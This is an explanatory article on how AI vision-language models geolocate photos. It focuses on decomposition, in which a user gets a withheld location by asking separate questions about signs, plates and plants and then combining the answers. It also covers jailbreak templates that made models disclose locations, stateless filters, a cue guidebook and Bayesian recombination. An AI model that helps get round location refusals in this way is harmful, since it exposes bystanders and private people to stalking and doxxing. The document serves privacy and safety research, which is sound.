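# Reconstructing a photo's location from separate questions about its visual details

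## Location requests, refusals and questions about details

Photo geolocation means using what a photograph shows to infer where it was taken. Investigators and hobbyists have long done this with maps and reference books. AI models that accept images as well as text can now do it too, and some providers have made their models decline requests for a location. A model that declines such a request may still answer separate questions about the plant at the roadside, the language on a sign or the format of a license plate, and a person can combine the answers to infer the location.

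In a hypothetical example, a photo shows a country road with a hand-painted board, a tree in yellow flower, a car stopped on the verge and no people. The car's plate is too far away to read, but it is clearly white with a blue band along the top. A user asks a model where the photo was taken, and the model declines to answer. The user then asks about the board's language, the plate format and the tree in separate requests, and the model answers each one. It says that the words are Portuguese, that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay share the plate design, and that the tree is a trumpet tree, which grows wild from Mexico to northern Argentina.

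No single reply locates the photo. Portuguese is an official language on four continents, four countries issue the plate, and the tree's range covers much of Latin America. Only Brazil fits all three, so the person can now infer the country, which the model had withheld. The inference may be wrong, since a Uruguayan town near the border might well put up a sign in Portuguese, but it is a far better guess than the person had at the start.

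### What the model does with a photo

Deleting a photo's metadata, which often includes the camera's coordinates, is a common precaution, but it does not prevent anyone from inferring the location from the visible scene. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) for the geolocation skills of AI models, strips the metadata from every image and relies on clues that anyone can check in the picture, such as road markings, signage styles and vegetation. A cue is a visible detail that is more common in some places than in others.

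Specialized software for locating photos came before the general models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort these older systems into two families in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Some divide the Earth's surface into cells and train a neural network to pick the right cell for a picture. Others search a large collection of photos with known coordinates for the closest match. Both kinds take a picture and return a place, but users could not ask them about a detail in the picture, such as a tree.

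A multimodal model that handles images and text, often called a vision-language model, can take a picture along with a question about anything in it. An encoder turns the picture into numbers in the same internal format that the model uses for words, and the language model then writes a reply based on both the picture and the question. There is generally no separate geolocation component that a provider could remove, because locating a photo draws on ordinary knowledge. The model can use the fact that trumpet trees grow in Brazil to answer a question about the tree or to help work out where the photo was taken. Newer "reasoning" models also work through intermediate steps before they reply, and as Wang and colleagues note, they can zoom in on an image and search the web.

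### How fine an answer is, and how fine it should be

How much a location reveals depends on its granularity, or how precisely it identifies the place. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, use five levels: country, city, neighborhood, exact place name (such as a particular restaurant) and coordinates. Each level normally reveals the broader ones, so a limit set at the neighborhood level must also block exact place names and coordinates. Photos differ in how precisely they can be located. Mendes and colleagues collected 1,000 stock photos that resemble social-media pictures and tend to be rich in clues. Their annotators could identify at least the city for all of them and the exact coordinates for 91%.

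Other work measures granularity by distance. Wang and colleagues count a guess as right at street level if it falls within 1 km of the true location, at city level within 25 km and at country level within 750 km, with further thresholds for regions and continents. This scale can disagree with the named levels, since a guess 100 km off counts as right at country level but may lie across a border. The roadside example stops at the coarsest of the five named levels, in a country of more than 200 million people, and would harm nobody. The same kind of inference about a photo of someone's front garden could give a much more precise location.

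How precise an answer should be varies from photo to photo, even when the question stays the same. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a precise answer suits a public landmark but may reveal something the owner never meant to share when the photo shows a private home. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of the setting and does not treat any type of information as private in itself.

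*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this idea. For each of 1,200 photos, annotators judged whether a model should abstain, give only the country or city, or give the exact location. Before deciding, they answered six simpler questions, including whether the place is recognizable, whether the photographer meant to capture it and whether a face is visible. A model over-discloses when it gives a finer location than people judge appropriate for the photo, for example by naming the site of a political protest, which could expose the people taking part. It under-discloses when it gives a coarser location than people judge appropriate, for example by declining to place the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower because a person is standing in front of it.

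Researchers disagree about who should decide how precisely a model may locate a photo. Mendes and colleagues proposed a setting that the image's owner controls, since a travel influencer may want followers to find the exact spot, while a private person posting from near home may accept a city at most. Yang and colleagues object that a fixed setting ignores what the picture shows. Their own approach has a weakness too, because the model has to guess from the picture what the owner wanted, and a stranger who uploads someone else's photo usually does not know either.

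### What a refusal is and where it can act

A refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of what the user asked for. Mendes and colleagues allow either a generic message that politely declines or a rewritten answer that leaves out the private detail. Chen and colleagues group abstention with any answer less specific than a country.

A provider can trigger a refusal at several points between the question and the reply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly study and deploy layered systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

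The developer first trains the model to decline certain requests, but developers also worry about making it decline too much. In the document that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic counts it as a failure when the model refuses a reasonable request over very unlikely harms, or judges a request harmful because of its superficial features. Anthropic also does not want the model to assist someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, but a question about a tree does not show that intention.

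A model may also have learned to withhold only a narrow kind of information. Wang and colleagues put location requests to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in more than 94% of refusals the models still described the visual cues in detail and withheld only the final location. Those descriptions give users much of what they need to infer the location without asking about any individual detail.

An input filter is a separate program, typically a classifier, that checks the request and can stop it before the model answers. An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes both kinds of filter, alongside training, for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A provider could build similar filters for location requests, and *Where on Earth?* recommends similar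 measures, in the form of refusal policies and classifier guidance that teach models when to decline fine-grained location requests.

For the roadside photo, an input filter that looks for location requests would block the request for the place but allow the question about the tree. An output filter that looks for place names would detect the four countries listed in the reply about the plate, but it would need a rule for whether such a list discloses the photo's location. The reply about the board contains only the name of a language, which is not a place name.

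Each of these mechanisms can work from the current request alone. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, call such safeguards "stateless" and write that most language-model services use them. A request-level refusal is a decision to answer or decline that uses only the current request, including any attached image. A request-level filter may therefore detect that a photo shows a private house even when the question is about the hedge, but it has no access to earlier requests or to what the user does with the reply. The moderation that Mendes and colleagues tested is not request-level, because their moderating models read the whole conversation up to the reply being judged.

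### Decomposition, and two things that resemble it

A cue question asks about one detail of a photo without asking where the photo comes from. Decomposition means asking several questions that the model answers in place of one that it would decline. Recombination means inferring the withheld answer from those separate answers, either outside the model or in another conversation. In the roadside example, this means comparing short lists of countries, which a person can do by hand.

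Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied automated decomposition of hazardous biology and chemistry questions. One language model broke a forbidden question into innocuous ones, sent these to a larger model behind input and output filters, and assembled an answer from the replies. Sun and colleagues describe a task as open to this method if the service refuses a direct request for it but allows each part on its own. Ordinary users must also ask for the parts, and the parts must be enough to complete the task together but not individually. Neither paper deals with photos, and the 91 test tasks Sun and colleagues used are ones a program can execute and check.

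Photos meet most of these conditions easily. The details of a photo are already separate and visible, so asking about them one at a time takes less skill than splitting a forbidden chemistry question into harmless pieces. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot complete the task without the service. This condition fits less well, because a viewer who knows South American trees and license plates can place the roadside photo without a model. The model supplies broader knowledge, since few people know the plants, plates and languages of every country.

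Decomposition differs from a jailbreak, in which the user frames a request so that the model itself produces the forbidden answer. Wang and colleagues did this with templates that assign the model a role and a task, and the templates could get both models to answer every location request. A filter can stop a jailbreak by catching the reply that contains the location, but decomposition produces no such reply. According to Glukhov and colleagues, a jailbreak succeeds when it forces a forbidden output, while a person who decomposes succeeds by inferring the answer from outputs that the rules permit. A provider could therefore make its model immune to jailbreaks without making the roadside inference any harder.

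Stepwise narrowing is easier to confuse with decomposition because it also spreads the work over several questions. In the version Yang and colleagues tested, the user asks for the country and then the city. Each question is still a location request, so a rule against such requests applies to it, and the model gives the location itself. Yang and colleagues point out that a user who means no harm may refine the answer over several turns out of curiosity, without realizing how much the photo reveals.

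In real conversations, location requests and questions about details overlap somewhat. Mendes and colleagues had annotators question GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, about where photos were taken, and told them to always refer to particular objects in the picture. In some of the resulting questions, annotators used a detail to ask for the city, so these are location requests. In another, an annotator asked whether the business named on a lamp was a historic establishment. This seems to be a question about the business, but the name may belong to a single address. A detail that points to one site or very few is an identifier, and one answer about an identifier can reveal more about a photo's location than all the answers about the Brazilian road.

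### Who asks, and who is at risk

Most people who ask such questions have ordinary reasons. A traveler sorting old pictures wants to know which town a photo shows. A botanist wants the species of a tree, and a translator wants the words on a sign. Reporters often need the location to check that footage shows what the person who posted it claims. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, ran 500 geolocation tests on language models and Google's image-search tool Lens, then repeated the trial with newer models, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Wang and colleagues also cite disaster response, where locating a photo quickly can speed up help.

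The people who could be harmed are usually not part of the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe a man who worked out where a Japanese pop performer lived from selfies she had posted, and then assaulted her. By their account he worked it out himself, and a model that does this for anyone who asks lowers the skill such a crime requires. Mendes and colleagues list stalking, targeted phishing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and they cite earlier research that used a few known locations to infer other places a person had probably visited. The campaign group Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* adds gendered threats and commercial misuse. Many of the people exposed never posted anything. Pictures with a bystander in the background are the largest category, at 30.8%, of the privacy-sensitive photos that Yang and colleagues gathered.

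A botanist and a stalker can ask a model the same question about a tree, possibly in the same words. Even if the model declines every request for a location, the person with the roadside photo can still get accurate answers about a sign, a license plate and a tree, and the country can be worked out from them. The question is whether refusals that judge each request separately can prevent this, and how much a provider's attempt to prevent it would hinder the botanist and the translator.

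## What a plant, a sign, a bollard or a license plate reveals about a place

A visual cue helps locate a photo when its likelihood, the probability of seeing it if the photo comes from a given place, differs between places. Most outdoor photos show some sky wherever they were taken, so seeing sky reveals almost nothing about the location. Shop signs in Thai are common in Thailand and rare in Norway, so seeing one is strong evidence for Thailand over Norway, though the photo could show a Thai restaurant in Oslo. A rare cue can still be useful. If only one country uses a certain type of roadside post, and only on one road in fifty, few photos will show it, but those that do almost certainly come from that country.

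Players of GeoGuessr, an online game that puts them in a Google Street View scene and asks where it is, have written down many such cues. *G3* (Luo, Biamby et al., 2022) uses a guidebook that one player wrote for beginners, which covers 102 countries and more than a dozen kinds of cue. *NAVIG* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) counts the nouns that five experienced players used to explain their guesses on YouTube. Roads, cars, poles and the languages on plates, signs and houses came up most.

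### Writing and license plates

A script or language narrows a photo's possible locations to the places that use it in public, which may be one country or more than twenty. According to the guidebook, the Cyrillic letters Ќ and Ѓ point only to North Macedonia. The Spanish word *calle* (street) appears throughout Spain and Latin America.

Local vocabulary can distinguish countries that share a language. *GeoExplain* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected explanations that GeoGuessr players posted on Reddit. One player saw election posters for a "presidente municipal" and favored Mexico over Peru, where the player expected candidates for "alcalde provincial". An answer that only identifies the language as Spanish would not support that inference.

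Writing in a photo can mislead because businesses borrow foreign words and languages share letters. Zhang and colleagues' system misplaced one photo after treating the shop name "KLICK" as German. According to the guidebook, players who already suspect Turkey can confirm it by finding ş or ç on a sign, but Albanian, French and Portuguese also use ç, so ç helps only a player who has ruled those languages out.

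License plates vary by color as well as by format. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) compiles a traffic handbook for six countries. Ordinary private cars have blue plates with white characters in China, white plates with green characters in Japan and white plates with black characters in India. Cars in Britain and Singapore have a white plate at the front and a yellow one at the back. The United States has no national design, because each state issues its own. A plate's appearance therefore tends to narrow a photo's location to one country or a few, and an American plate can narrow it to a state.

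A license plate's color alone may not identify the country. A yellow plate could be on the back of a British car, on one of Japan's small "kei" cars or, according to the GeoGuessr guidebook, on an ordinary car in Israel. A plate also shows where the owner registered the car, which may not be where the photo was taken. Foreign cars are common near land borders and on holiday routes.

### Roads, plants and the sun

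Road equipment is a good cue because authorities buy it in bulk to a standard design. In GeoGuessr, bollards are the short posts that mark the edge of a road. According to the guidebook, Greek bollards have a thick red rectangle on the front, and the white wooden posts with a black base that hold Thai road signs are unique in the world. Details like these can point to a single country, while painted lines more often point to a group of countries. Dashed white lines along the edge of the road, for example, are common in Denmark, Norway, Iceland and Sweden.

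Zhang and colleagues describe how one player used such details. Single yellow road lines and the language on the signs suggested Asia, large spikes on top of concrete poles narrowed the options to Japan and Korea, and black and yellow guardrails ruled out Japan.

Countries also copy each other's standards. In the handbook that Ma and colleagues compiled, Singapore has British-style signs, white center lines, traffic on the left and zebra crossings with Belisha beacons (amber globes on striped poles). Including the plate colors, five details fit both countries, largely because the details have a common origin. Standards also change. India now paints its center lines yellow, but many older roads still have white ones.

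A wild plant narrows a photo to the species' natural range, which is often a climate zone and seldom a country. One rule in the guidebook is that birch trees grow only north of the 40th parallel. Luo and colleagues could not assign this rule to any country because it covers a whole band of the globe. The rule is also false, since river birch grows wild in Florida and Himalayan birch in Nepal, though it may still help players as a rule of thumb.

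Ornamental plants are a bigger problem because people grow them outside their native range. The jacaranda is native to South America, but it lines streets in South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Gardeners in Florida and Australia grow trumpet trees, so the tree in the roadside photo is weaker evidence for Latin America than its wild range suggests. A jacaranda alone is better evidence about a place's winters than about its continent.

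At best, the sun's position shows which hemisphere a photo was taken in. North of the tropics the midday sun is always in the south, and south of the tropics it is always in the north. The player who chose Mexico over Peru also cited the sun in the south, but this clue is less reliable within the tropics, where the site and all of Peru lie. At the site, about 20 degrees north, the midday sun is in the north from late May to late July. In Peru it is in the south for weeks or months around December. GeoGuessr shows players a compass, but to use the sun in an ordinary photo, a viewer needs another way to tell which direction the camera faced.

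### From cue to identifier

A cue such as a language is reasonably likely to appear in photos from across a large area, while an identifier, such as a shop name with a phone number, has almost no chance of appearing outside a few places. There is no sharp line between cues and identifiers, and one object can contain both.

The information on a Chinese license plate narrows gradually from the country to a single car. The blue color suggests the country. The first character stands for the province, the letter after it for the city or prefecture that issued the plate, and the remaining five characters complete the car's unique registration. An Indian plate similarly starts with two letters for the state and two digits for the local registration office. The full number identifies a vehicle and potentially its owner, but not where the photo was taken, because the car can move.

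Names on buildings can also narrow a location to anything from a country to an exact spot. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the system searched a map for "Bradesco", a large Brazilian bank, and found the wrong place with that name. A bank's name is better evidence for a country than for a street. In another example, a hotel name matched one hotel in England and one in Ontario, and the architecture ruled out the Canadian one. In a third, the system considered a restaurant's name together with details such as the climate, and a map search then helped it place the photo within a meter of the right spot, 144 km closer than its earlier estimate.

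Zhang and colleagues' tests also suggest that general cues help more in finding the broad region, while searchable names help more in finding the street-level location. One part of their system reasons about the climate, buildings and roads in the whole image. Another crops out signs and houses and looks them up in guidebooks and on a map. The best version placed 66.9% of test images within 750 km of the true location. That share fell by 4 percentage points without the general reasoning and barely changed without the look-up. The share placed within 1 km fell from 0.7% to 0.2% without the look-up and to 0.5% without the reasoning. These 1 km figures rest on very few images, since most Street View scenes contain no name that a map search can find.

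In 50 GeoGuessr games, human players with time to consult maps and guidebooks got 42% right at street level, compared with 4% for the best version of the system. The system did better at identifying countries, with 86% right to the players' 76%. So whether a detail works as an identifier depends partly on which directories are available and how patiently someone searches them. A list of permitted topics therefore cannot separate cues from identifiers, because "signs" and "license plates" would each include both.

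### Guidebook Grounding and its successors

Luo and colleagues presented their method, Guidebook Grounding, as the first to show that written knowledge could help a program locate photos. They kept the 3,832 guidebook sentences that mention a place and collected Street View images from 90 countries. The program had to name the country where each image was taken.

A language model first converted each sentence of the clues into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each image, a trained component called an attention layer then gave every sentence a weight between 0 and 1 according to how relevant it seemed. The program averaged the sentence vectors using those weights, combined the result with a numerical summary of the image, and passed both to a classifier that chose among the countries.

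Nobody had recorded which clues were visible in which images, so during training the researchers counted a sentence as relevant to an image if it mentioned the image's country. The average image had 76 relevant sentences. Three quarters of the training signal rewarded the model for picking out those sentences, and one quarter for naming the country. At test time the model received only the image and the full set of clues.

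On the validation images, which the researchers also used to tune the method, the first guess was the right country 70.2% of the time (top-1), and the first five guesses included it 92.2% of the time (top-5). On a separate test set with 40 images per country, the figures were 70.3% and 91.8%. The best earlier method they compared it with, an image-only network called ISN, reached 65.3% and 88.2%.

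An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a system, showed where the gain came from. Luo and colleagues ran it with ISN's image summary alone and again with a second summary from CLIP, a general model of images and text. These are the top-1 results on the test set:

| Text supplied to the classifier | ISN | ISN and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| Unrelated news sentences | 65.6% | 60.4% |
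| Guidebook, without relevance training | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Guidebook, with relevance training | 69.7% | 70.3% |

In the ablation, extra text alone did not help, and the guidebook helped most after the model was trained to link its sentences to countries. This relevance training also gives the model additional training in matching images to countries, and Luo and colleagues report no run that combined it with meaningless sentences. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional training rather than from the guidebook's information about bollards.

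For the same reason, a clue can be heavily weighted even if it describes nothing in the picture. When the model placed a Hungarian scene in Bulgaria, its ten most heavily weighted clues included the one about Greek bollards. Luo and colleagues attribute many such errors to scenes that could plausibly come from several countries.

Later systems relied more on the model's own knowledge. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes GeoReasoner, a 2024 system built by training a vision-language model first on about 3,000 clues from geography games and then on 70,000 street images. *GeoRC* (2026) criticizes GeoReasoner's reasoning as limited to facts that game communities had posted. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the guidebook outside the model and retrieved entries whose pictures resembled the cropped sign or house. According to *Thinking with Map* (2026),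 the newest systems use a general model that inspects cues such as climate and architecture, reasons about where they overlap and can call external tools.

General models soon outperformed the 2022 method, even without a guidebook. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-VL, a general model with 7 billion parameters, placed 66.7% of images within 750 km without extra training, against 14.6% for Luo and colleagues' model. The latter outputs only countries, so even a correct answer can be more than 750 km off in a large country, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Where on Earth?* found that web search and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve results when visual clues were limited, and that models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others.

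### Recognizing a country without knowing its plates

A model may recognize a country and still be wrong about its license plates. Ma and colleagues tested this with 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States. The questions never name the country. In about a quarter of them, the model has to infer the country from signs, plates, vehicles and road markings, then answer a question about local rules or plates, and the answer may not be visible in the scene.

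Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The best overall, InternVL3-8B, answered between 27% (Japan) and 49% (China) of these questions correctly when asked directly, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. When the prompt included the relevant rule, it answered between 51% and 69% correctly. They also sorted a sample of errors by hand and attributed 84% of InternVL3-8B's errors in Japan, and 77% in India, to missing knowledge of local rules.

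InternVL3-8B made errors about license plates even when it recognized the country. For a Chinese street scene, it correctly suggested China but described private cars there as having white plates with black characters. It described the plates in the image the same way, whereas a version that the researchers had retrained on local rules reported blue plates with white characters. For an American scene, the original model identified the country but described its plates as typically black. For an Indian scene, it gave the correct plate format but still chose the wrong option.

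A person who relies on such answers to locate a photo could end up in the wrong country. The results do not show how often this would happen, partly because Ma and colleagues asked models to go from a country to its plates, while a cue question usually goes from a plate to the countries that use it. They also left out proprietary models, including the ones most people use. InternVL3-8B answered 48.5% of all the benchmark's questions correctly with the image removed, against 61.0% with it, so a good part of its score did not depend on the scene.

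### Looking up where a cue occurs

An answer about a visual cue helps locate a photo only if someone knows, or can look up, where that cue occurs. A reply that a roadside post is white with a thick red rectangle becomes evidence about the location when combined with the fact that Greek bollards look like this. A model may supply that fact too, as it did for the plate in the roadside example.

If a model only described a visual detail, hobby guidebooks could often link it to a place. The guide that Luo and colleagues used is organized by type of cue as well as by country, so a reader can look up a bollard without having a country in mind. Zhang and colleagues combined it with Plonk It, another GeoGuessr community site, to get 6,227 clues with matching pictures. Cheng and colleagues gathered 40,350 explanations of how players had worked out locations. All of this material came from public web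 pages.

The guidebooks have gaps. The one Luo and colleagues used reflects a single player's experience, and GeoGuessr players learn mostly from Street View, whose coverage is sparsest in Africa. Some clues, such as whether Google's camera car is visible in scenes from the United Arab Emirates, would not help with an ordinary photo.

How much a model adds also depends on the type of cue. Anyone can see that a post has a red rectangle, but they still need to know which country uses such posts, which a guidebook may list. Plants are usually harder to identify. Few people can name a tree from a photo, but once they have the name, they can look up its range in any reference work on plants.

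## How separate answers combine into a location

In the roadside example, three short lists of countries overlapped only in Brazil. Comparing lists treats every cue as either possible or impossible in a country, but real cues are rarely that definite. A Uruguayan border town may have a sign in Portuguese, and a person who rules out Uruguay because of the sign cannot reconsider it, however well the later answers fit. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, avoids this problem because a cue can make a place less probable without ruling it out.

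### Bayes' rule with five invented countries

The rule starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives each place before considering a cue. It multiplies each prior by the cue's likelihood in that place. Scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each place after considering the cue. In symbols:

P(place | cue) = P(cue | place) × P(place) / P(cue)

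The vertical bar means "given". P(cue) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidate places, and dividing by it makes the places' probabilities add up to 1.

With several cues, the posterior from each cue becomes the prior for the next. If the cues are independent within each place, which is often not true in practice, this is the same as multiplying the prior by all the likelihoods and scaling once at the end.

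Suppose a photo of a public road comes from one of five invented countries, A to E, each with a prior of 0.2. A model has answered separate questions about the language on a sign, the design of a license plate and a roadside plant. The middle columns show how likely each cue is in a photo from each country.

| Country | Prior | Language | Plate | Plant | Product of likelihoods | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
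| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The language alone gives A a probability of 0.45, the same as B. The plate alone gives A 0.42, the same as C, and the plant alone gives it 0.29, lower than D. All three together give A 0.89, because A is the only country where all three are fairly common.

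The result also depends on the priors. If only one photo in fifty came from A, and the other four countries shared the rest equally, the same three answers would give A a probability of 0.39, barely above B's 0.36. Someone who starts with equal priors will therefore guess small or rarely photographed countries too often.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely candidates, so choosing among five equally likely countries takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. When the candidates are not equally likely, the uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate. Entropy falls as the leading candidate becomes more probable. After the three answers it is 0.66 bits, so the answers have supplied 1.66 of the 2.32 bits. Choosing A at this point would still be wrong about one time in nine.

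### The order of the answers does not matter

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the questions does not affect the final posterior. If the person asks about the language, then the plate, then the plant, the probability of A goes from 0.45 to 0.80 to 0.89. In the reverse order, it goes from 0.29 to 0.61 to 0.89.

The computer scientist James Hays makes a similar observation about human experts in his lecture notes, *Geolocation*. For *GeoRC*, which Hays co-wrote, three top GeoGuessr players wrote out the evidence behind their guesses step by step. They often worked from large regions to small ones, but Hays points out that their reasoning still holds if a reader rearranges the steps, whereas order is critical in a mathematical proof. The players' final answer tends to lie where the plausible regions for the different cues overlap.

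In one example from the notes, the player starts with a black license plate with white text, which they associate with Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. They then use black chevrons on yellow road signs, which are found in Malaysia, Indonesia and some other countries, and a sign in English and Arabic, which they take to favor Malaysia. Using the clues in reverse order leads to the same country.

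According to *GeoRC*, experts usually need only a few key points to place a scene in a country or region, and they do not all choose the same ones, so their explanations leave out a lot. Three expert players explained the same 150 scenes, and a language model scored how well their explanations matched on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 57, compared with 98 for a paraphrase of the same explanation and 2 for an explanation of a different scene. The players still named the right country for 90% to 97% of the scenes. Their explanations did overlap, and according to *GeoRC*, two sets of true statements with nothing in common are unlikely to lead to the same country. But often no single question is enough to identify the country, and a person who cannot answer the question about the license plate may still be able to identify it from the road markings.

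The order in which cues are considered affects how much each one seems to contribute. In the five-country example, the plant reduces the uncertainty by 0.23 bits if it comes first and by 0.32 bits if it comes last. Whether a cue adds little therefore depends on which other cues the person already has.

### Shared causes and wrong answers

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that among photos from the same country, seeing one cue does not change the probability of seeing another. The cues can still be correlated across countries. For example, Thai writing and Thai road-sign posts often appear in the same photo because both are common in Thailand, and the calculation already accounts for this.

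Multiplying the national figures gives the wrong probability when something other than the country links the cues. Suppose that the 5% of D's photos with the language on a sign all come from a border district where half the cars have the plate, compared with one in ten nationally. The probability of seeing both cues in a photo from D is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. Multiplying the national figures gives 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, which is a fifth of the correct value.

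People can also count the same evidence twice. A person might ask about a plate's color and then its layout, although one regulation sets both. If every plate with the right color also has the right layout, the second answer adds no information. Multiplying by the plate likelihoods again would still raise A from 89% to 95% and cut B from 7% to under 1%. Climate likewise affects the plants, the soil and often the shape of the roofs, so three answers about a dry landscape may contain little more information than one.

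A wrong answer can do more damage. Suppose the photo comes from B and the car does not have the plate design in the table. The likelihoods of its absence are 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If the model answers the plate question correctly, B has a posterior of 0.66 and A has 0.24. If it wrongly reports that the car has the plate, the posteriors are those in the table, 0.89 for A and 0.07 for B. The correct answers about the language and the plant make the mistake look more convincing, because both also fit A.

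The remedy is to include the model's reliability in the likelihoods. If the model is right about the plate four times in five, whether or not the car has the design, the chance that it reports the design falls from 0.8 to 0.68 for A and C and rises from 0.1 to 0.26 for the others. The final probability of A is then 0.77. However, few people will know the error rate for a particular kind of question, and the fluency of a reply about a license plate doesn't indicate it.

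*GeoRC* documents real errors of this kind and calls them geographic misattribution, meaning that the model treats a detail shared by several countries as unique to one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech scene in Germany because it mistook a white roadside post with an orange reflector for the standard German design, and it described the post as its most definitive evidence. One of the expert players identified the post as a type found in Czechia and Slovakia, then used the white lines at the road's edge to favor Czechia. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model gave the post a likelihood near zero everywhere outside Germany, so no other cue could correct the guess.

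Adding reasons does not make a guess more reliable if they all depend on the same first impression. In Hays's notes, the three players recognize a South African scene by its wooden electricity pole and the insulators on it. GPT-5 placed the scene in South Australia and gave eight supporting observations, including eucalyptus trees, reddish soil and the sun in the north. The sun is also in the north in South Africa, and eucalyptus is common there. Hays suspects that models often settle on one location from an overall impression and then produce reasons for it without considering alternatives. He grants that the experts' explanations may also be rationalizations, but says they are accurate.

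Asking about each detail separately may not make the answers independent, because the model sees the whole photo every time. If the scene resembles Germany, that could influence its answers about both a post and a blurred word on a sign. Someone combining the answers would then count two mistakes with the same cause as independent evidence.

### Combining cues by formula and in words

*Which Country is This?* (Menzner, Mittag and Leidner, 2023) describes Country Guesser, an early program that combines cues but deliberately keeps them separate. It ranks the countries a Google Street View panorama might show. Its components include an image captioner from 2021 and an object detector from 2022, so it shows what such parts could do before general vision-language models replaced them.

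Country Guesser has six components. The first finds the sun to determine the hemisphere. The second reads any text, identifies the language and checks for place names. The third compares the overall colors of the scene with the average colors of each country. The fourth writes a caption, and the program compares its words with those in the captions it typically produces for each country. The fifth does the same with lists of detected objects. The sixth uses the colors of license plates, since Google blurs the characters. The program combines the results using weights that the researchers tuned on separate data. These weights can limit double counting, because a component that mostly repeats another can receive a low weight.

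The researchers tested the program on 220 panoramas, two from random places in each of 110 countries. It did much better than chance, but its first choice was usually wrong. The correct country came first in 35 cases, or 16%, and its median rank was 7. Random guessing would put the correct country first about twice, with a median rank of about 55.

Menzner and colleagues also removed the components one after another. Each row in this table shows the average rank of the correct country after removing that component and all those above it, so lower numbers are better:

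| Component removed | Average rank |
|---|---|
| None | 14.70 |
| License plates | 14.66 |
| Text and languages | 14.93 |
| Objects | 15.17 |
| Sun position | 15.74 |
| Colors (only captions remain) | 19.73 |

Removing the license plate and text components made almost no difference, which seems to contradict the experience of GeoGuessr players. The result reflects the limits of the components more than the value of the cues. The program could use only the color of a blurred plate. Many panoramas contain no readable text, while every panorama has colors and can have a caption, so an average over all panoramas doesn't show how much a sign helps in the scenes that have one. The order of removal also matters, because the researchers removed plates and text while four other components were still in place. They did not test how well either would do alone.

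NAVIG (Zhang et al., 2025) combines evidence in words rather than with a fixed formula. A vision-language model receives the photo, written reasoning about the whole scene, and notes on particular details, then names a place. The best version missed the true location by 965 km on average, 14% less than the 1,124 km for its underlying model, Qwen2-VL, without the added reasoning.

Combining cues in words is more flexible than using a fixed set of detectors, because the model can use cues that nobody planned for. It is also harder to check. NAVIG assigns no explicit likelihoods, so nobody can see whether it has counted the climate twice or given too much weight to a shop name. Written reasoning also does not always improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2-VL in NAVIG without first training it on explanations by GeoGuessr players, it placed 60.9% of images within 750 km of the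 true location, compared with 66.7% without written reasoning.

NAVIG's explanations named countries much more accurately than smaller places. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the places mentioned in the explanations. The country was right in 79.6% of cases. About half of the explanations also named a smaller place, such as a city or a street, and those were right only 3.0% of the time. One explanation suggested Chaco, in northern Argentina, for a photo from Trelew, in Patagonia. The check required an exact match, so a neighboring town would have counted as wrong, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

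### How much information a precise location takes

Finding the square kilometer where a photo was taken requires about four times as much information as finding the country. Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, so if each is equally likely, picking the right one takes log₂ 149,000,000, or about 27 bits. Choosing among the 110 countries that Country Guesser covers takes 6.8 bits, and choosing among the 7,011 regions used by a 2017 system in Hays's notes takes 12.8 bits.

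One square kilometer is close to a limit in California law. The state's privacy act gives extra protection to "precise geolocation". According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this means data that is derived from a device and used, or intended to be used, to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (about 564 meters). That circle covers almost exactly one square kilometer. The phrase "derived from a device" fits a phone's coordinates, but it is less clear whether it covers a location inferred from a tree and a road sign. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses the radius as a threshold for scoring models' guesses. It also starts from Earth's land area when measuring leaked location information in bits.

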